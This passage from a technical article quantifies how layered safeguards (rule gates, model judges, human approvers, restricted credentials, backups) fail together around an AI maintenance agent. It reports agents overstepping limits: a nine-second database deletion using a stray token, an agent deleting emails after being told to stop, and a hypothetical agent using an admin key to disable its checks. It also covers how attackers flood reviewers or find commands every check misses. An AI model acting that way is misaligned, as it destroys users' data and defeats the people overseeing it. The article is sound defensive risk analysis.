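where n is the number of times a year that the operator practises or performs the response. The rate is 2.2% for an alarm that comes once a year and 0.08% for one that comes 250 times. At 25,000 times a year, or 100 every working day, it rises to 20%. They designed the formula for alarms, so the last figure is a large extrapolation, but it would disqualify the approver.

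### Which calls to send to a person

Suppose the agent makes 120 calls an hour. If the reviewer has to approve them all, 63% of the dangerous ones get through in the illustrative model. Now suppose that a fixed rule sends only deletions and other irreversible actions to the reviewer, 12 an hour, and that these include 95% of the dangerous calls. The reviewer catches 90% of those, so the share that gets through is

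1 − 0.95 × 0.9 = 0.145

or 14.5%. Under these assumptions, selective review is better as long as the rule selects more than 41% of the dangerous calls. It also makes it harder to flood the reviewer with requests. In Turan's simulation, an attacker hid one malicious action among 50 harmless ones. The attack succeeded 40% of the time when the system sent 88% of routine actions to the reviewer, but never when it sent 26%.

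*Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) recommends asking for confirmation when an action is irreversible, ambiguous or outside the agent's ordinary scope. A program can recognise many irreversible actions from the tool and its arguments, but detecting ambiguity usually takes a model. If a model judge chooses which calls the approver sees, the approver cannot catch dangerous calls that the judge considers safe. The company should therefore send every database deletion to the approver, whatever the judge decides.

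Letting users choose the rules may not help. Yan had a third group of participants set "allow", "ask" or "never" for four kinds of action. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, then approved two-thirds of the excessive actions they were asked about. They felt as much in control as the other groups, though they blocked fewer excessive actions.

Another option is to let the agent work and stop it when something goes wrong. Experienced Claude Code users approve more actions automatically but also interrupt the agent more often. This approach suits edits that version control can reverse. But the deletion at PocketOS took nine seconds, too fast for anyone to stop, and Yan recounts a case of an agent that kept deleting a safety researcher's emails after she had told it to stop. Reviewing a plan beforehand may prevent more harm than watching the agent work. *Comparing Human Oversight Strategies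 for Computer-Use Agents* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested four kinds of oversight with 48 people. Agents took fewer problematic actions under plan-based oversight, but people did not become correspondingly better at stopping the ones they could see.

A seven-day delay before permanent deletion makes human intervention after the agent acts much more useful. When orders-41 goes offline, the provider's alert reaches the engineer on duty without passing through the agent. The engineer then has days to take one clear action, cancelling the deletion. This arrangement meets the conditions for an operator's response better than most approval prompts do. If the same team approves deletions and answers the alert, the company can credit only one of the two, and the alert is probably better for a busy database. For a rarely used archive, the company should send an alert for every pending deletion.

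### Do people catch what models miss?

The best argument for keeping the human approver is that people and models fail on different inputs. Anthropic examined the dangerous actions that its judge had allowed and found that the judge had usually identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. For example, a user who writes "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) may not want the agent to overwrite the branch's history. The user knows what they meant, so asking them directly could catch this kind of error.

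The tester study shows much less benefit from combining the two. The judge missed 116 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, and people blocked only 6 of those 116. Human approval behind this judge would therefore have had a failure probability of about 0.95. But these testers had no special knowledge of the project, and an engineer who recognises orders-41 as the live database would be much more likely to block such commands.

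An approver who adds little protection can still take the blame. Tom Lawton, Ibrahim Habli and colleagues warned in 2024 that doctors could become "liability sinks" for medical AI, held responsible for errors they had little power to prevent. An engineer who approves the hundredth request of the day is in a similar position. If the investigation stops at that engineer's approval, the company may not fix the wrong label or the uninformative request. Approval also belongs among the weaker measures in the order of controls that safety engineers at the University of York recommend.

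In the database example, the approver should get a value of 1, meaning no credit, if the request shows only the command and the agent's explanation. The value can fall to 0.1 if the program supplies independent facts, requests are rare, the engineer has written criteria, and drills support the figure. The drills should use deletions that the judge has allowed, mixed in with real requests without warning, and the program must block these deletions whatever the engineer answers. The engineer must answer 29 out of 29 correctly, the same standard as for the judge.

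The gate and the approver together must let through no more than one in 1,000 of the deletions that get past the judge. If the approver is credited with a 0.1 probability of failure, the gate can fail on up to one in 100 of those deletions. Without that credit, the gate can fail on no more than one in 1,000.

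## Measure how often the checks miss the same case

The company needs a gate that lets through no more than one in 100 of the dangerous deletions that get past the judge, or one in 1,000 if the approver is given no credit. Testing the gate alone can't measure how often it misses deletions that the judge has also missed, which is the rate the calculation needs. Suppose a tester gives the judge and the gate the same 1,000 dangerous deletions, and each misses 100. If 30 deletions get past both, the gate misses 10% of all dangerous deletions but 30% of those that the judge missed.

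### Two checks on one command

The formula that gave a joint miss rate of 4.5% for two judges also applies to a gate and a judge. The share of dangerous commands that both miss is

p₁p₂ + φ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

where p₁ and p₂ are the two checks' miss rates and φ (phi) is the correlation between their misses. The first term is what multiplication predicts, and the second corrects for overlap.

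The formula holds for any pair of checks because it follows from the definition of correlation. Suppose a check scores 1 when it misses a command and 0 when it catches it. The joint miss rate is the average of the product of the two scores. In *Modelling software design diversity*, Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001) write this average as p₁p₂ plus the covariance of the scores. The covariance is φ times the product of the scores' standard deviations. Each standard deviation is √(p(1 − p)), so their product is the square root in the formula.

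If φ is zero, knowing that one check missed a command does not change the chance that the other missed it. A positive φ means that the checks miss the same commands more often than they would by chance, and a negative φ means less often. In the tester's results, 0.03 = 0.01 + 0.09φ, so φ is about 0.22.

A small correlation between checks matters more when the checks are better. If two checks each miss one command in ten, a correlation (φ) of 0.1 raises the joint miss rate from 1% to 1.9%. If each misses only one in 100, the same φ raises it from 0.01% to 0.11%, which is eleven times the rate predicted for independent checks.

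Comparing φ between pairs of checks is risky because φ can reach 1 only when both checks have the same miss rate. If one check misses 10% of commands and the other misses 50%, φ is only 0.33 even when the second check misses everything the first one misses.

Both checks must also receive the same input. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026), a study of defences against prompts that trick a model into harmful answers, distinguishes two tests. The first attacks each safeguard separately and compares which harmful requests get through. The second takes the prompts produced by attacking each safeguard and runs them unchanged against the others. Only the second measures the joint miss rate of a stack, because a prompt tuned to defeat one safeguard may fail against another.

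### Why separately built checks fail together

Two checks generally won't fail independently, even if their developers never spoke to each other, because some cases are harder than others for everybody. Eckhardt and Lee (1985) showed this in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*.

Imagine all the programs that developers might have written for a task. The difficulty θ of a case is the share of those programs that would fail on it. If two teams work independently, their programs both fail on that case with probability θ². Averaged over all cases, the joint failure rate is

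mean of θ² = (mean of θ)² + variance of θ

The first term is again the rate multiplication gives. The variance is never negative, so the true rate is at least that high, and it is higher whenever difficulty varies.

Suppose that 80% of dangerous commands are easy, and a check misses 2.5% of them. The other 20% are hard, and a check misses 40% of those. The average miss rate is

0.8 × 0.025 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.1

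so multiplication predicts that two checks will both miss 1%. The actual joint miss rate is

0.8 × 0.025² + 0.2 × 0.4² = 0.0325

or about 3.3%, with a φ of 0.25. The reason is that a miss is evidence of a hard command. Before the first check runs, the chance that a command is hard is 20%. If the first check misses it, the chance is 80%, and the second check's chance of missing it rises from 10% to 32.5%. Littlewood (1996), in *The impact of diversity upon common mode failures*, explains the same effect with two emergency cooling pumps. If one pump fails to start, conditions are probably hard on pumps of that type, so the other is more likely to fail too.

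For this reason, adding more checks of the same kind helps less than expected. In the example, a third check reduces the joint miss rate to 1.3% and a fourth to 0.5%, while multiplying the individual miss rates would give 0.1% and 0.01%. Nearly all the commands that the earlier checks miss are hard, so each new check reduces the rate by a factor of about 2.5 instead of 10.

Eckhardt and Lee prove that programs fail independently only if practically every case is equally difficult. If difficulty is concentrated in a few cases, multiplying the programs' failure rates can badly underestimate how often they fail together, even when those rates are low. In an invented example from Littlewood and colleagues, no program fails on 99% of cases, and the average program fails on 0.58% of all cases. Multiplying the failure rates gives a 0.0034% chance that two programs fail together, but the actual figure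 is 0.37%, about 110 times as high. Eckhardt and Lee also calculated that five programs deciding by majority vote would bring the failure probability below one in a billion if failures were independent, but that seventeen would be needed with a spread of difficulty they considered reasonable.

Nobody can use this model to calculate the joint miss rate of a real stack, because measuring θ would require many independently written programs for the same task. The results are also averages over all the pairs that developers might have built, so a particular pair may, by luck, have no failures in common. The model gives a reason to expect overlap, but only testing the actual checks can show how much there is.

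### Deliberately different methods

Eckhardt and Lee assumed that both teams found the same cases difficult. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, dropped that assumption. If the teams use methods A and B, each method has its own difficulty, and the joint failure rate is

(mean of θ<sub>A</sub>) × (mean of θ<sub>B</sub>) + covariance of θ<sub>A</sub> and θ<sub>B</sub>

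Unlike a variance, a covariance can be negative. Suppose that 20% of commands are hard for A only, a different 20% are hard for B only, and the rest are easy for both. With the same miss rates as before, each check still misses 10% on average, but the joint miss rate is now

0.2 × 0.4 × 0.025 + 0.2 × 0.025 × 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.025² = 0.0044

This is less than half of what independence would give. A rule gate and a model judge could conceivably come close to this arrangement. The gate misses a deletion hidden inside a script, but the judge might recognise it if it can read the script. The judge misses a plainly worded deletion of a database it misclassifies as disposable, but the gate would block the deletion based on the number of recent writes.

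Negative covariance is theoretically possible, but Littlewood and colleagues see no way to justify assuming it for a real system. Littlewood and Miller calculated correlations from two experiments and found one positive and one negative, the latter from a rather contrived experiment. If method B is much less reliable than method A, a program built with A and one built with B may fail together more often than two programs built with A.

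### Twenty-seven programs for one task

Knight and Leveson's 1986 paper, *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, reports the best-known experiment on this question. Twenty-seven students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine, each wrote a program from the same specification without discussing it with one another. The programs read simulated radar data and decided whether to launch a missile interceptor. Each program had to pass 200 random tests to enter the experiment. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million more tests and compared the results with those of a separate, heavily tested program.

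Six of the programs never failed, and the worst failed on fewer than 1% of the tests. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 tests, whereas independent failures at the same individual rates would have produced about 126 such tests. Eight programs failed together on two of the tests. One program from Virginia failed 323 tests, and one from Irvine failed all of the same tests. If their failures had been independent, the two programs would probably never have failed on the same test. The φ for this pair is 0.59, the highest value their unequal failure rates allow.

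About half of the faults involved two or more programs. Some were subtle mistakes that Knight and Leveson did not blame on the specification. For example, four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong answers when the arithmetic has limited precision. Yet that mistake made more than one program fail on the same test only eight times. Looking for shared mistakes is therefore a poor substitute for running the programs on the same cases.

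The programs were only 327 to 1,004 lines long, and most of the students had less than a year of outside experience, but the most experienced real-time programmer among them made several of the same mistakes as the others. Knight and Leveson cautioned that the result might not extend to other tasks and did not make redundant programs useless. According to Littlewood and colleagues, groups of three programs that voted were on average about ten times as reliable as single programs, although some groups were less reliable than some single programs.

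### A rule gate and four model judges

There seems to have been no comparable measurement for checks on an agent's actions until October 2026, when Yang tested a rule gate and four model judges on 1,119 actions, each labelled "allow", "warn" or "block". The 560 labelled "block" are the dangerous ones.

The actions came from three collections. The gate's developers had tuned its 174 patterns on the first and patched the gate after it missed cases in the second. The third covered cloud accounts, build systems and other areas that the patterns did not target. The judges were GPT-5.5 and three Claude models (Haiku, Sonnet and Opus), though an older version of Opus answered some requests. Yang hid the written description of each action from the judges because it often named the threat.

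The gate missed 13.4% of the 560 dangerous actions, and Opus missed 10.5%. If their misses were independent, both would miss 1.4% of the actions, and they missed 1.3% (7 actions). Haiku also missed 10.5%. If the two judges' misses were independent, both would miss 1.1%, but they missed 5.2% (29 actions, φ = 0.43). Adding Haiku to Opus therefore halved the misses, while adding the gate cut them by a factor of eight, even though the gate alone missed more than Haiku.

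To compare stacks of different sizes, Yang converts the joint miss rate into a number of multiplication-equivalent layers. This is the number of independent layers that would let through the same share of dangerous actions if each had the stack's average miss rate. The average is the geometric mean g, which for two checks is √(p₁p₂), and the number of layers is

n = ln(joint miss rate) ÷ ln(g)

Two checks that each miss 10% count as two layers if they both miss 1%, and as 1.3 layers if they both miss 5%.

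Complete overlap gives one layer (n = 1) only when the checks have equal miss rates. Suppose one check misses 50% of dangerous actions, the other misses 10%, and the first misses everything the second misses. The joint miss rate is 10% and g is 22%, so n is 1.54, even though the weaker check adds no protection. Yang calls this value the floor, calculates it as ln(lowest miss rate) ÷ ln(g), and reports it beside every result.

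The judges and the gate could also send an action to a person for review. This escalation counts as a miss in the table, which uses the stricter of Yang's two scoring rules, but as a catch in the percentages above for the gate, Opus and Haiku.

| Stack | Dangerous actions that every check missed, of 560 | Equivalent layers | Floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any two judges | 27 to 53 | 1.22 to 1.44 | 1.02 to 1.17 |
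| Three Claude judges | 32 | 1.46 | 1.13 |
| All four judges | 19 | 1.65 | 1.13 |
| Gate and one judge | 7 to 14 | 1.86 to 2.09 | 1.01 to 1.09 |
| Gate and all four judges | 2 | 2.77 | 1.14 |

The correlation was statistically significant for all six pairs of judges (φ between 0.33 and 0.60) but for none of the four pairs of a gate and a judge (φ between −0.03 and 0.05). Yang found a similar pattern when he repeated the test with fixed versions of the Claude models. DeepSeek, a judge from another supplier, overlapped with the other judges about as much as the Claude models did with one another.

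Two of the 560 actions got past all five checks, still far more than the average of 0.02 expected if the checks had failed independently.

A check's accuracy when used alone poorly predicted how many dangerous actions it would catch that other checks had missed. Yang took each possible group of three judges and counted how many of the dangerous actions they missed would be caught by one more check. Across the four groups, the gate caught 86 and a fourth judge caught 22. Extra rules for cloud services cut the gate's own miss rate from 13.9% to 11.1%, but caught nothing that any of the groups had missed. A crude list of 50 patterns missed 86% of the dangerous actions, but caught nine that the groups had missed. A company choosing its next check should test it on the cases that its current checks miss.

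Yang could not establish why the judges' misses overlap. Shared difficulty accounted for 32% to 62% of the excess overlap, depending on how escalations were counted and which other checks Yang used to identify difficult actions. Disguised commands do not seem to explain the overlap, because after allowing for difficulty, two judges missed them together less often than they did other commands, though Yang had very few such cases.

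### How far the result extends

Yang found no correlation between the gate and the judges but did not establish that they fail independently. The planned test used the odds ratio, which compares the gate's odds of missing an action that a judge missed with its odds of missing one that the judge caught. Independence gives a ratio of 1, and Yang required the range of plausible values to lie between 0.5 and 2. None of the four gate-judge pairs passed. For the gate and GPT-5.5, the range was 0.3 to 10, so their misses might overlap heavily or hardly at all. All four pairs met a second, looser criterion, but so did two judges whose misses clearly overlapped, and Yang rejected the criterion.

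Combining the three collections may also make the gate look more independent than it is. It did worst on the third collection, where the Claude judges did best, and this contrast lowers the overall correlation. When Yang compared actions only with others from the same collection, the odds ratios for the gate and the four judges were between 1.7 and 4.0. None was statistically distinguishable from 1, but all were above it, which suggests some overlap.

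On the third collection, the gate missed 52.9% of the dangerous actions, compared with about 6% on each of the other two. Even if its misses were completely independent of the judge's, a gate like that would stop only about half of the dangerous actions that get past the judge. Stacks of a gate and a judge beat pairs of judges in all 12 comparisons on the second collection, but in only one of 12 on the third. For the maintenance agent, a gate that omits the cloud provider's own commands would likewise miss dangerous actions, however little it has in common with the judge.

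All three collections came from the project that built the gate, so Yang also tested a set of risky command-line scripts from another team. These were much harder. Of 558 scripts, the gate missed 431 and the judges each missed between 336 and 407. On a scale where 0 is complete overlap and 1 is independence, pairs of gate and judge scored 0.43 to 0.49, down from 0.86 to 1.10 on the original actions. Pairs of judges scored 0.11 to 0.19, so pairing a judge with the gate was still more useful than pairing it with another judge.

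Nobody in these tests was trying to defeat the checks. If an attacker avoids all the gate's patterns, the joint miss rate rises to the judge's own miss rate, even if φ was low on ordinary dangerous actions.

### Counting escalations

The results also depended on how escalations were scored. GPT-5.5 sent 47 of the 560 dangerous actions to a person, while the other checks each sent between 2 and 17. If an escalation counts as a catch, GPT-5.5 missed 1.4% of the dangerous actions and was easily the most accurate check. If it counts as a miss, GPT-5.5 missed 9.8%, about the same as the others.

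By Yang's count, the choice reversed five conclusions, though a few only became stronger or weaker. GPT-5.5 lost its lead in accuracy and no longer seemed less correlated with the other judges. The apparent advantage of using a judge from another supplier shrank by half. GPT-5.5 had seemed to catch 21 actions that all three Claude judges missed, but eight of those were escalations. On the second collection, stacks with a gate outperformed pairs of judges in all 12 comparisons, up from 6.

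The right rule depends on how often the human approver stops escalated actions. GPT-5.5 allowed eight dangerous actions outright and escalated 47. If the approver stops nine out of ten escalated actions, about 13 of the 560 get through, or 2.3%. If the approver stops only 13.6%, as testers did in the Anthropic-commissioned study, about 49 get through, or 8.7%. A company without drill results should count every escalation as a miss. It should also avoid counting the approver twice, once in the judge's miss rate and again as a separate layer.

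### How many dangerous cases a test needs

Yang's 7 joint misses out of 560 are consistent with a true rate from 0.5% to 2.6%. In the first collection, none of the 129 dangerous actions got past both the gate and any judge. If the gate misses 6% of dangerous actions and a judge misses about 10%, independent checks would be expected to jointly miss fewer than one of the 129. Moderately correlated checks could therefore have produced the same result as easily as independent ones.

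The table shows how many dangerous cases a tester needs. The middle column is the number needed to show with 95% confidence that the joint miss rate is below a limit, assuming the checks never miss the same case during the test. The last column is the number that would produce ten joint misses on average, which is enough to estimate the rate to within a factor of about two.

| Joint miss rate | Cases needed with no joint miss | Cases needed for about ten joint misses |
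|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 29 | 100 |
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 1,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 10,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 100,000 |

Higher confidence requires more cases. According to Littlewood and colleagues, a tester needs about 4,600 demands without a failure to be 99% confident that the failure rate is at most one in 1,000. A single joint miss also raises the requirement, from 2,995 cases to about 4,740 at 95% confidence.

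The company's requirement concerns the deletions that the judge misses, so only those count as tests of the gate. The gate must block 299 of them without missing any to support a limit of one in 100. If the judge misses one dangerous deletion in ten, the tester needs about 3,000 dangerous deletions to find that many, or about 30,000 to support a limit of one in 1,000. If the judge catches all 29 deletions in its own test, that test leaves no missed deletions for testing the gate.

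The cases must also differ in ways that matter to the checks. A program can produce 3,000 deletions by changing the database name, but a gate that ignores the name treats them all as one case. The proportion of hard cases matters too. In the example with easy and hard commands, 3.3% of commands got past both checks when 20% were hard. If only 5% of the tester's commands are hard, 0.9% will get past both, and the company will underestimate its risk almost fourfold.

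For a small rule gate, verification can replace some of this testing. Bloomfield and Rushby explain that when a program has run through a period of testing without failures, and there is no other evidence, it has only about an even chance of getting through another period of the same length. If engineers already have strong grounds to believe that the program contains no relevant faults, the same test makes it likely to run ten times as long without a failure. A company can get such grounds for a fifty-line gate with a precise specification, but not for a model judge.

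## Calculate the remaining risk

Even a thorough test of the gate and the judge covers only part of the company's stack, which also includes an approver and could include a restricted credential and a separate backup. To show by testing that all five parts together fail on no more than one demand in 10,000, the company would have to test about 30,000 dangerous deletions. A person would have to answer the approval requests, and somebody would have to restore the backup whenever a deletion got through. It is more practical to calculate the remaining risk from what the company knows about each part, allowing for causes that make several parts fail together.

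### The beta factor

The usual allowance in process safety is the beta factor, written β. It is the fraction of a component's failures that come from a cause it shares with the rest of its group. As Hauge, Hoem and colleagues explain in *Common Cause Failures in Safety Instrumented Systems* (2015), the standard model assumes that a shared cause disables every component in the group. If each of n similar layers fails with probability p, the probability that they all fail is approximately

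βp + ((1 − β)p)ⁿ

The first term covers the shared causes, and the second covers the case in which every layer fails for reasons of its own. With p and β both equal to 0.1, the results are

two layers: 0.01 + 0.09² = 0.018

three layers: 0.01 + 0.09³ = 0.011

If the layers were independent, the third would reduce the probability tenfold, from 0.01 to 0.001. Here it removes only about two-fifths of the risk, and adding more layers cannot bring the probability below 0.01. Dung and Mai illustrate defence in depth with layers that each fail one time in ten and together fail once in ten billion, which requires ten independent layers. With a β of 0.1, ten such layers would fail together about once in a hundred.

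Early values of β came from expert judgement. A method Humphreys published in 1987 calculates β from eight weighted features of a plant's design, operation and environment, and gives values between 0.01% and 30%. The international standard IEC 61508 has a checklist of about 40 yes-or-no questions on matters such as physical separation and staff training. The checklist gives 0.5% to 5% for the logic that triggers a shutdown, and 1% to 10% for sensors and valves. Engineers usually have to improve several answers before the value changes.

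Hauge and colleagues compared such β values with experience at six Norwegian oil and gas installations. With staff from the installations, they went through some 12,000 maintenance notifications and picked out the dangerous failures that had a shared cause. They suggest values from 11% for relief valves to 20% for fire dampers, whereas the industry's handbook had assumed 5% to 7%. For two layers that each fail once in a hundred demands, raising β from 5% to 15% makes a joint failure almost three times as likely.

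Even with good records, the estimate of β depends on the method used. The six installations had 54 dangerous level-sensor failures, 13 of them in three shared events that disabled nine, two and two sensors. Dividing 13 by 54 gives a β of 0.24. Treating each event as the failure of one pair gives 0.13, and a third method, which allows for the size of the group, gives 0.18.

### Why there is no accepted beta for agent safeguards

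Nobody has comparable records for the safeguards around software agents. The nearest substitute is Yang's test, which gives very different values of β for different pairs of safeguards. Two of the judges, Opus and Haiku, overlapped enough to imply a β of about 0.46. The gate and Opus overlapped no more than independent checks would have, which implies a β of zero, but the test was too small to establish that they fail independently.

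A β measured this year may also be wrong next year. In Yang's tests, Claude Sonnet 5 missed 95 of the 560 dangerous actions, while the older Sonnet 4.6 missed 21. Another run, recorded as using Sonnet 4.6 but with different prompts and batches, missed 38. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025) warns that past failures may not predict future risks when capabilities advance quickly. An attacker who looks for cases that both checks miss would also raise β.

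A company should therefore use the joint miss rate of its own checks if it has measured it, and calculate the effect of each shared cause it knows about. Using a β value from hardware instead would be a guess.

### The database example recalculated

The maintenance agent tries to delete the production database ten times a year, and the company can tolerate one loss in 1,000 years from this cause. The company first calculated the risk by assigning each of four safeguards a failure probability of 0.1, and the result met the target exactly.

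The system prompt now gets no credit, because the ten attempts already include its effect. For the gate and the judge, the company uses Yang's joint miss rate of 0.013 until it has tested its own. It assumes that the approver accepts half of the deletions that both checks miss. That is much better than the testers in Anthropic's study did, and without drills to support it, a strict analyst would give the approver no credit.

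10 × 1 × 0.013 × 0.5 = 0.065 losses per year

The company should expect to lose its data about once in 15 years, which is 65 times the tolerable rate.

Suppose the company then gives the agent a credential that cannot delete anything in the production account. There is a 0.02 probability that somebody has set the credential's rights too broadly or left a production database in the wrong account. The company also sets up a separate backup, which has a 0.05 probability of failing to restore. The table shows what happens to the ten attempts at each layer.

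| Layer | Probability of failure | Losses per year if this were the last layer | About one loss in |
|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt | 1 | 10 | 5 weeks |
| Rule gate and model judge | 0.013 | 0.13 | 8 years |
| Human approval | 0.5 | 0.065 | 15 years |
| Restricted credential | 0.02 | 0.0013 | 770 years |
| Separate backup | 0.05 | 0.000065 | 15,000 years |

The two new layers reduce the rate a thousandfold, and the result is about 15 times better than the target.

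Now suppose that one administrator account controls both the credential's rights and the backups. On one demand in fifty, the account's key is somewhere the agent can find it, and the agent uses it, as the PocketOS agent used a stray token. Both layers then fail together. On the other 98% of demands, they fail together only if each fails for its own reasons. The probability that both fail is

0.02 + 0.98 × 0.02 × 0.05 = 0.021

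instead of 0.001, and the rate of losses becomes

0.065 × 0.021 = 0.0014 per year

or one in about 730 years, which misses the target. The backup now only about halves the rate, which would be 0.0026 with the credential alone. Without the shared account, it reduced the rate twentyfold.

A borrowed β would have hidden this problem. If the company had applied the usual formula to these two layers with a β of 0.1, using the geometric mean of their failure probabilities, it would have got 0.0003 losses a year and concluded that the stack was good enough. Hauge and colleagues describe a similar shared component on an oil installation, where several emergency valves closed too slowly during a fire, probably because a recent overhaul had left air in the hydraulic unit that powered them all. They recommend modelling such a unit as a separate source of failure.

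The result would be much worse if the administrator account could also switch off the gate, the judge and the approval step. An agent that used the key to do so would meet no working layer, and the company could lose its data

10 × 0.02 = 0.2 times a year

or once in five years. That is three times as often as before it added the credential and the backup.

### Which input matters most

A sensitivity analysis varies the inputs to see how much the result changes. The table starts from the stack with the shared administrator account, at 0.0014 losses a year, and changes one input at a time.

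| Input | Value used | Range tried | Losses per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempted deletions per year | 10 | 5 to 18 | 0.0007 to 0.0025 |
| Gate and judge both miss | 0.013 | 0.005 to 0.08 | 0.0005 to 0.0084 |
| Approver accepts | 0.5 | 0.1 to 1 | 0.0003 to 0.0027 |
| Credential wrongly scoped | 0.02 | 0.002 to 0.2 | 0.0013 to 0.0019 |
| Restore fails | 0.05 | 0.005 to 0.5 | 0.0013 to 0.0019 |
| Administrator account exposed | 0.02 | 0.002 to 0.2 | 0.0002 to 0.013 |

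The range for attempted deletions assumes that the company counted ten in a full year of logs, and it would be wider with less data. The upper value for the gate and the judge comes from Yang's collection of unfamiliar cloud and database actions, where the gate and one judge together missed up to 7 of 87 dangerous actions. The last three ranges are guesses that extend a factor of ten in each direction.

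The exposure of the administrator account affects the result most. Making the credential or the backup ten times more reliable hardly changes the rate, because an exposed key defeats both however reliable they are. If the company puts them under separate administrators whose keys the agent cannot reach, the rate returns to 0.000065. The account's exposure is also the input with the least evidence behind it, so the company has good reason to remove the shared account instead of trying to estimate its exposure more accurately.

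Changing one input at a time can understate the uncertainty, since several estimates may be wrong at once. If there are 18 attempts a year, the joint miss rate is 0.08 and the approver accepts everything, the stack with the shared account would lose the data about once in 33 years. With separate administrators, the same pessimistic values give one loss in about 700 years, which is still close to the target.

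### When to use a fault tree

The calculation for the shared account used a small fault tree, which works back from the accident to its causes. The data is lost if the gate and the judge both miss the deletion, the approver accepts it, and either the administrator account is exposed or the credential and the backup both fail for separate reasons.

Layers of protection analysis cannot represent that "either". An analyst who overlooks the shared account gets 0.000065 losses a year, while one who notices it and credits only the less reliable of the two layers gets 0.0033. The fault tree's result, 0.0014, is between the two. *Dependent, Independent and Pseudo-Independent Protection Layers in Risk Analysis* makes the same point about a gas pipeline, where assuming independence may be too optimistic and ignoring a partly dependent layer may be too pessimistic. According to *Evaluating Protection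 Layers That Are Not Independent*, layers in process plants are often separate except for a shared power supply, component or location.

A fault tree is worth drawing whenever one fault appears under more than one layer and the simple answer is near the target. In the database example, the forgotten promotion of a test copy is such a fault, because it defeats both the credential and any backup that selects databases by label. Suppose one of the ten attempts each year arises this way, and the gate, judge and approver catch it as often as the others. Even with separate administrators, that one attempt contributes

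1 × 0.013 × 0.5 = 0.0065 losses per year

which is a hundred times the 0.000065 calculated for all ten. If the company backs up every database regardless of its label, the contribution falls to 0.0003 and the total meets the target again.

*SIL Allocation for Mitigation Safety Functions* (2025) notes that fault trees require specialised tools and expertise. That is true for a refinery, but a tree with half a dozen faults fits on one page. Finding the shared faults is the difficult part, and the dependency matrix is a good place to start.

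### Reporting the result

The inputs are accurate only to an order of magnitude, so the company should report the result as about one loss in a thousand years, not as 0.0014. The difference between 0.0014 and the target of 0.001 is too small to matter, but it matters that the stack with the shared account has no margin.

A useful report might read: "We expect to lose the production database through a mistake by the agent about once in a thousand years. Changing one assumption at a time gives estimates from once in 80 years to once in 5,000 years. The result depends most on how often the agent could obtain the administrator key, and we guessed that frequency." The report should also state that this estimate covers only this cause of loss.

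"Once in a thousand years" is also easy to misread, because no agent will run unchanged for that long. It means a chance of about one in a thousand during the coming year, if the agent, its workload and its safeguards stay the same.

*Safety and environmental standards for fuel storage sites* requires a record that an outsider can follow, with reasons for the assumptions and values chosen. In *A Discussion of Some Common Pitfalls*, Chambers and Pearson (2011) list possible sources for those values, "not necessarily in order", starting with a site's own performance records and ending with manufacturers' data. They warn that identical figures in two sources may have been copied, and they want a conservative value where the evidence is weak. For an agent, the miss rate that a judge's supplier publishes is equivalent to manufacturers' data.

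### False precision

One objection is that several of these inputs are guesses, and multiplying them to get 0.000065 makes them look like knowledge. Process safety has many examples of this problem. One engineer told Chambers and Pearson that his company had always used certain error probabilities, but he did not know where they came from. In one analysis, two operators checked the same tank level, and the analyst multiplied an error probability of 0.001 for each to get one in a million. The operators worked together, so their errors were probably related, and there was no good evidence for either probability.

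Research on agents has the same problem. In *From Agent Failure Paths to Quantified Residual Risk*, Karim, Sitharaman and colleagues (2026) calculate a score of 2,563,283 for a warehouse robot with corrupted sensor data. They caution that the scores do not correspond to any amount of money or physical damage and should only be compared with one another, but a seven-digit score looks like a measurement of actual loss.

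A calculation can also leave out the event that eventually happens. In 2008 an electrical fault at the Large Hadron Collider released several tonnes of helium into its tunnel. The flow was well above that of the maximum credible incident in an earlier risk analysis, as Sakharov recounts in *Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics* (2026). A sensitivity analysis does little to catch this kind of error if nobody thinks to try a large enough value.

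A company still makes these assumptions if it leaves them unwritten. If it runs the agent behind four safeguards and considers that safe enough, it is assuming that they rarely fail together, but nobody can check that assumption until it is stated. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) says that "everyone recommends layers and nobody says what a layer is worth". Writing down 0.1 for the approver at least gives somebody a reason to ask for the drill results. At the collider, engineers could correct the maximum because it had been stated, and they revised both the scenario and the protection.

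Comparisons between designs are also more reliable than the rates. Sharing the administrator account makes losses 21 times as frequent whether the agent attempts one deletion a year or a hundred, because the demand frequency, the joint miss rate and the approver's error rate are the same in both designs and cancel out. The ratio depends only on the three probabilities for the account, the credential and the backup.

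Imperfect numbers can still lead to sensible decisions. Chambers and colleagues found serious errors in the tank-overfill analyses they reviewed after Buncefield, yet 11 of the 15 led to a recommendation for a new or better shut-off system, and the reviewers thought such recommendations were right given the uncertainties. But in three analyses, the calculated risk already met the target with the existing protection, and a company that wants to avoid spending money can choose its inputs to get that result. Readers should therefore be suspicious of the first version of the database example, in which four values of 0.1 met the target exactly.

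The reply seems stronger, as long as the company has some evidence of how often the accident sequence starts. The agent's logs provide this evidence for its mistakes, but the company has almost none for an agent that pursues a goal of its own, and any frequency assigned to that cause would be invented. In that case it is better to leave the frequency blank, give no credit to any safeguard the agent could defeat, and list the safeguards that would remain.

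## Test the assembled layers and retest after changes

The company calculated its remaining risk from miss rates measured on a fixed set of dangerous commands. The result holds only if the agent's real attempts resemble that set and every safeguard still works as it did during the test. An attacker, a hidden fault or a software update can make the result wrong.

### Opponents who adapt

Suppose the gate and the judge both miss the same command out of 1,000 in the collection, and it restores an empty snapshot over a live database. An agent that makes ordinary mistakes will seldom propose that command. But an attacker who discovers that it works can plant it in every maintenance ticket, and nearly every attempt will get past both checks. The joint miss rate of 0.001 doesn't apply to these attempts, because it describes the collection's mix of commands and the attacker uses only one.

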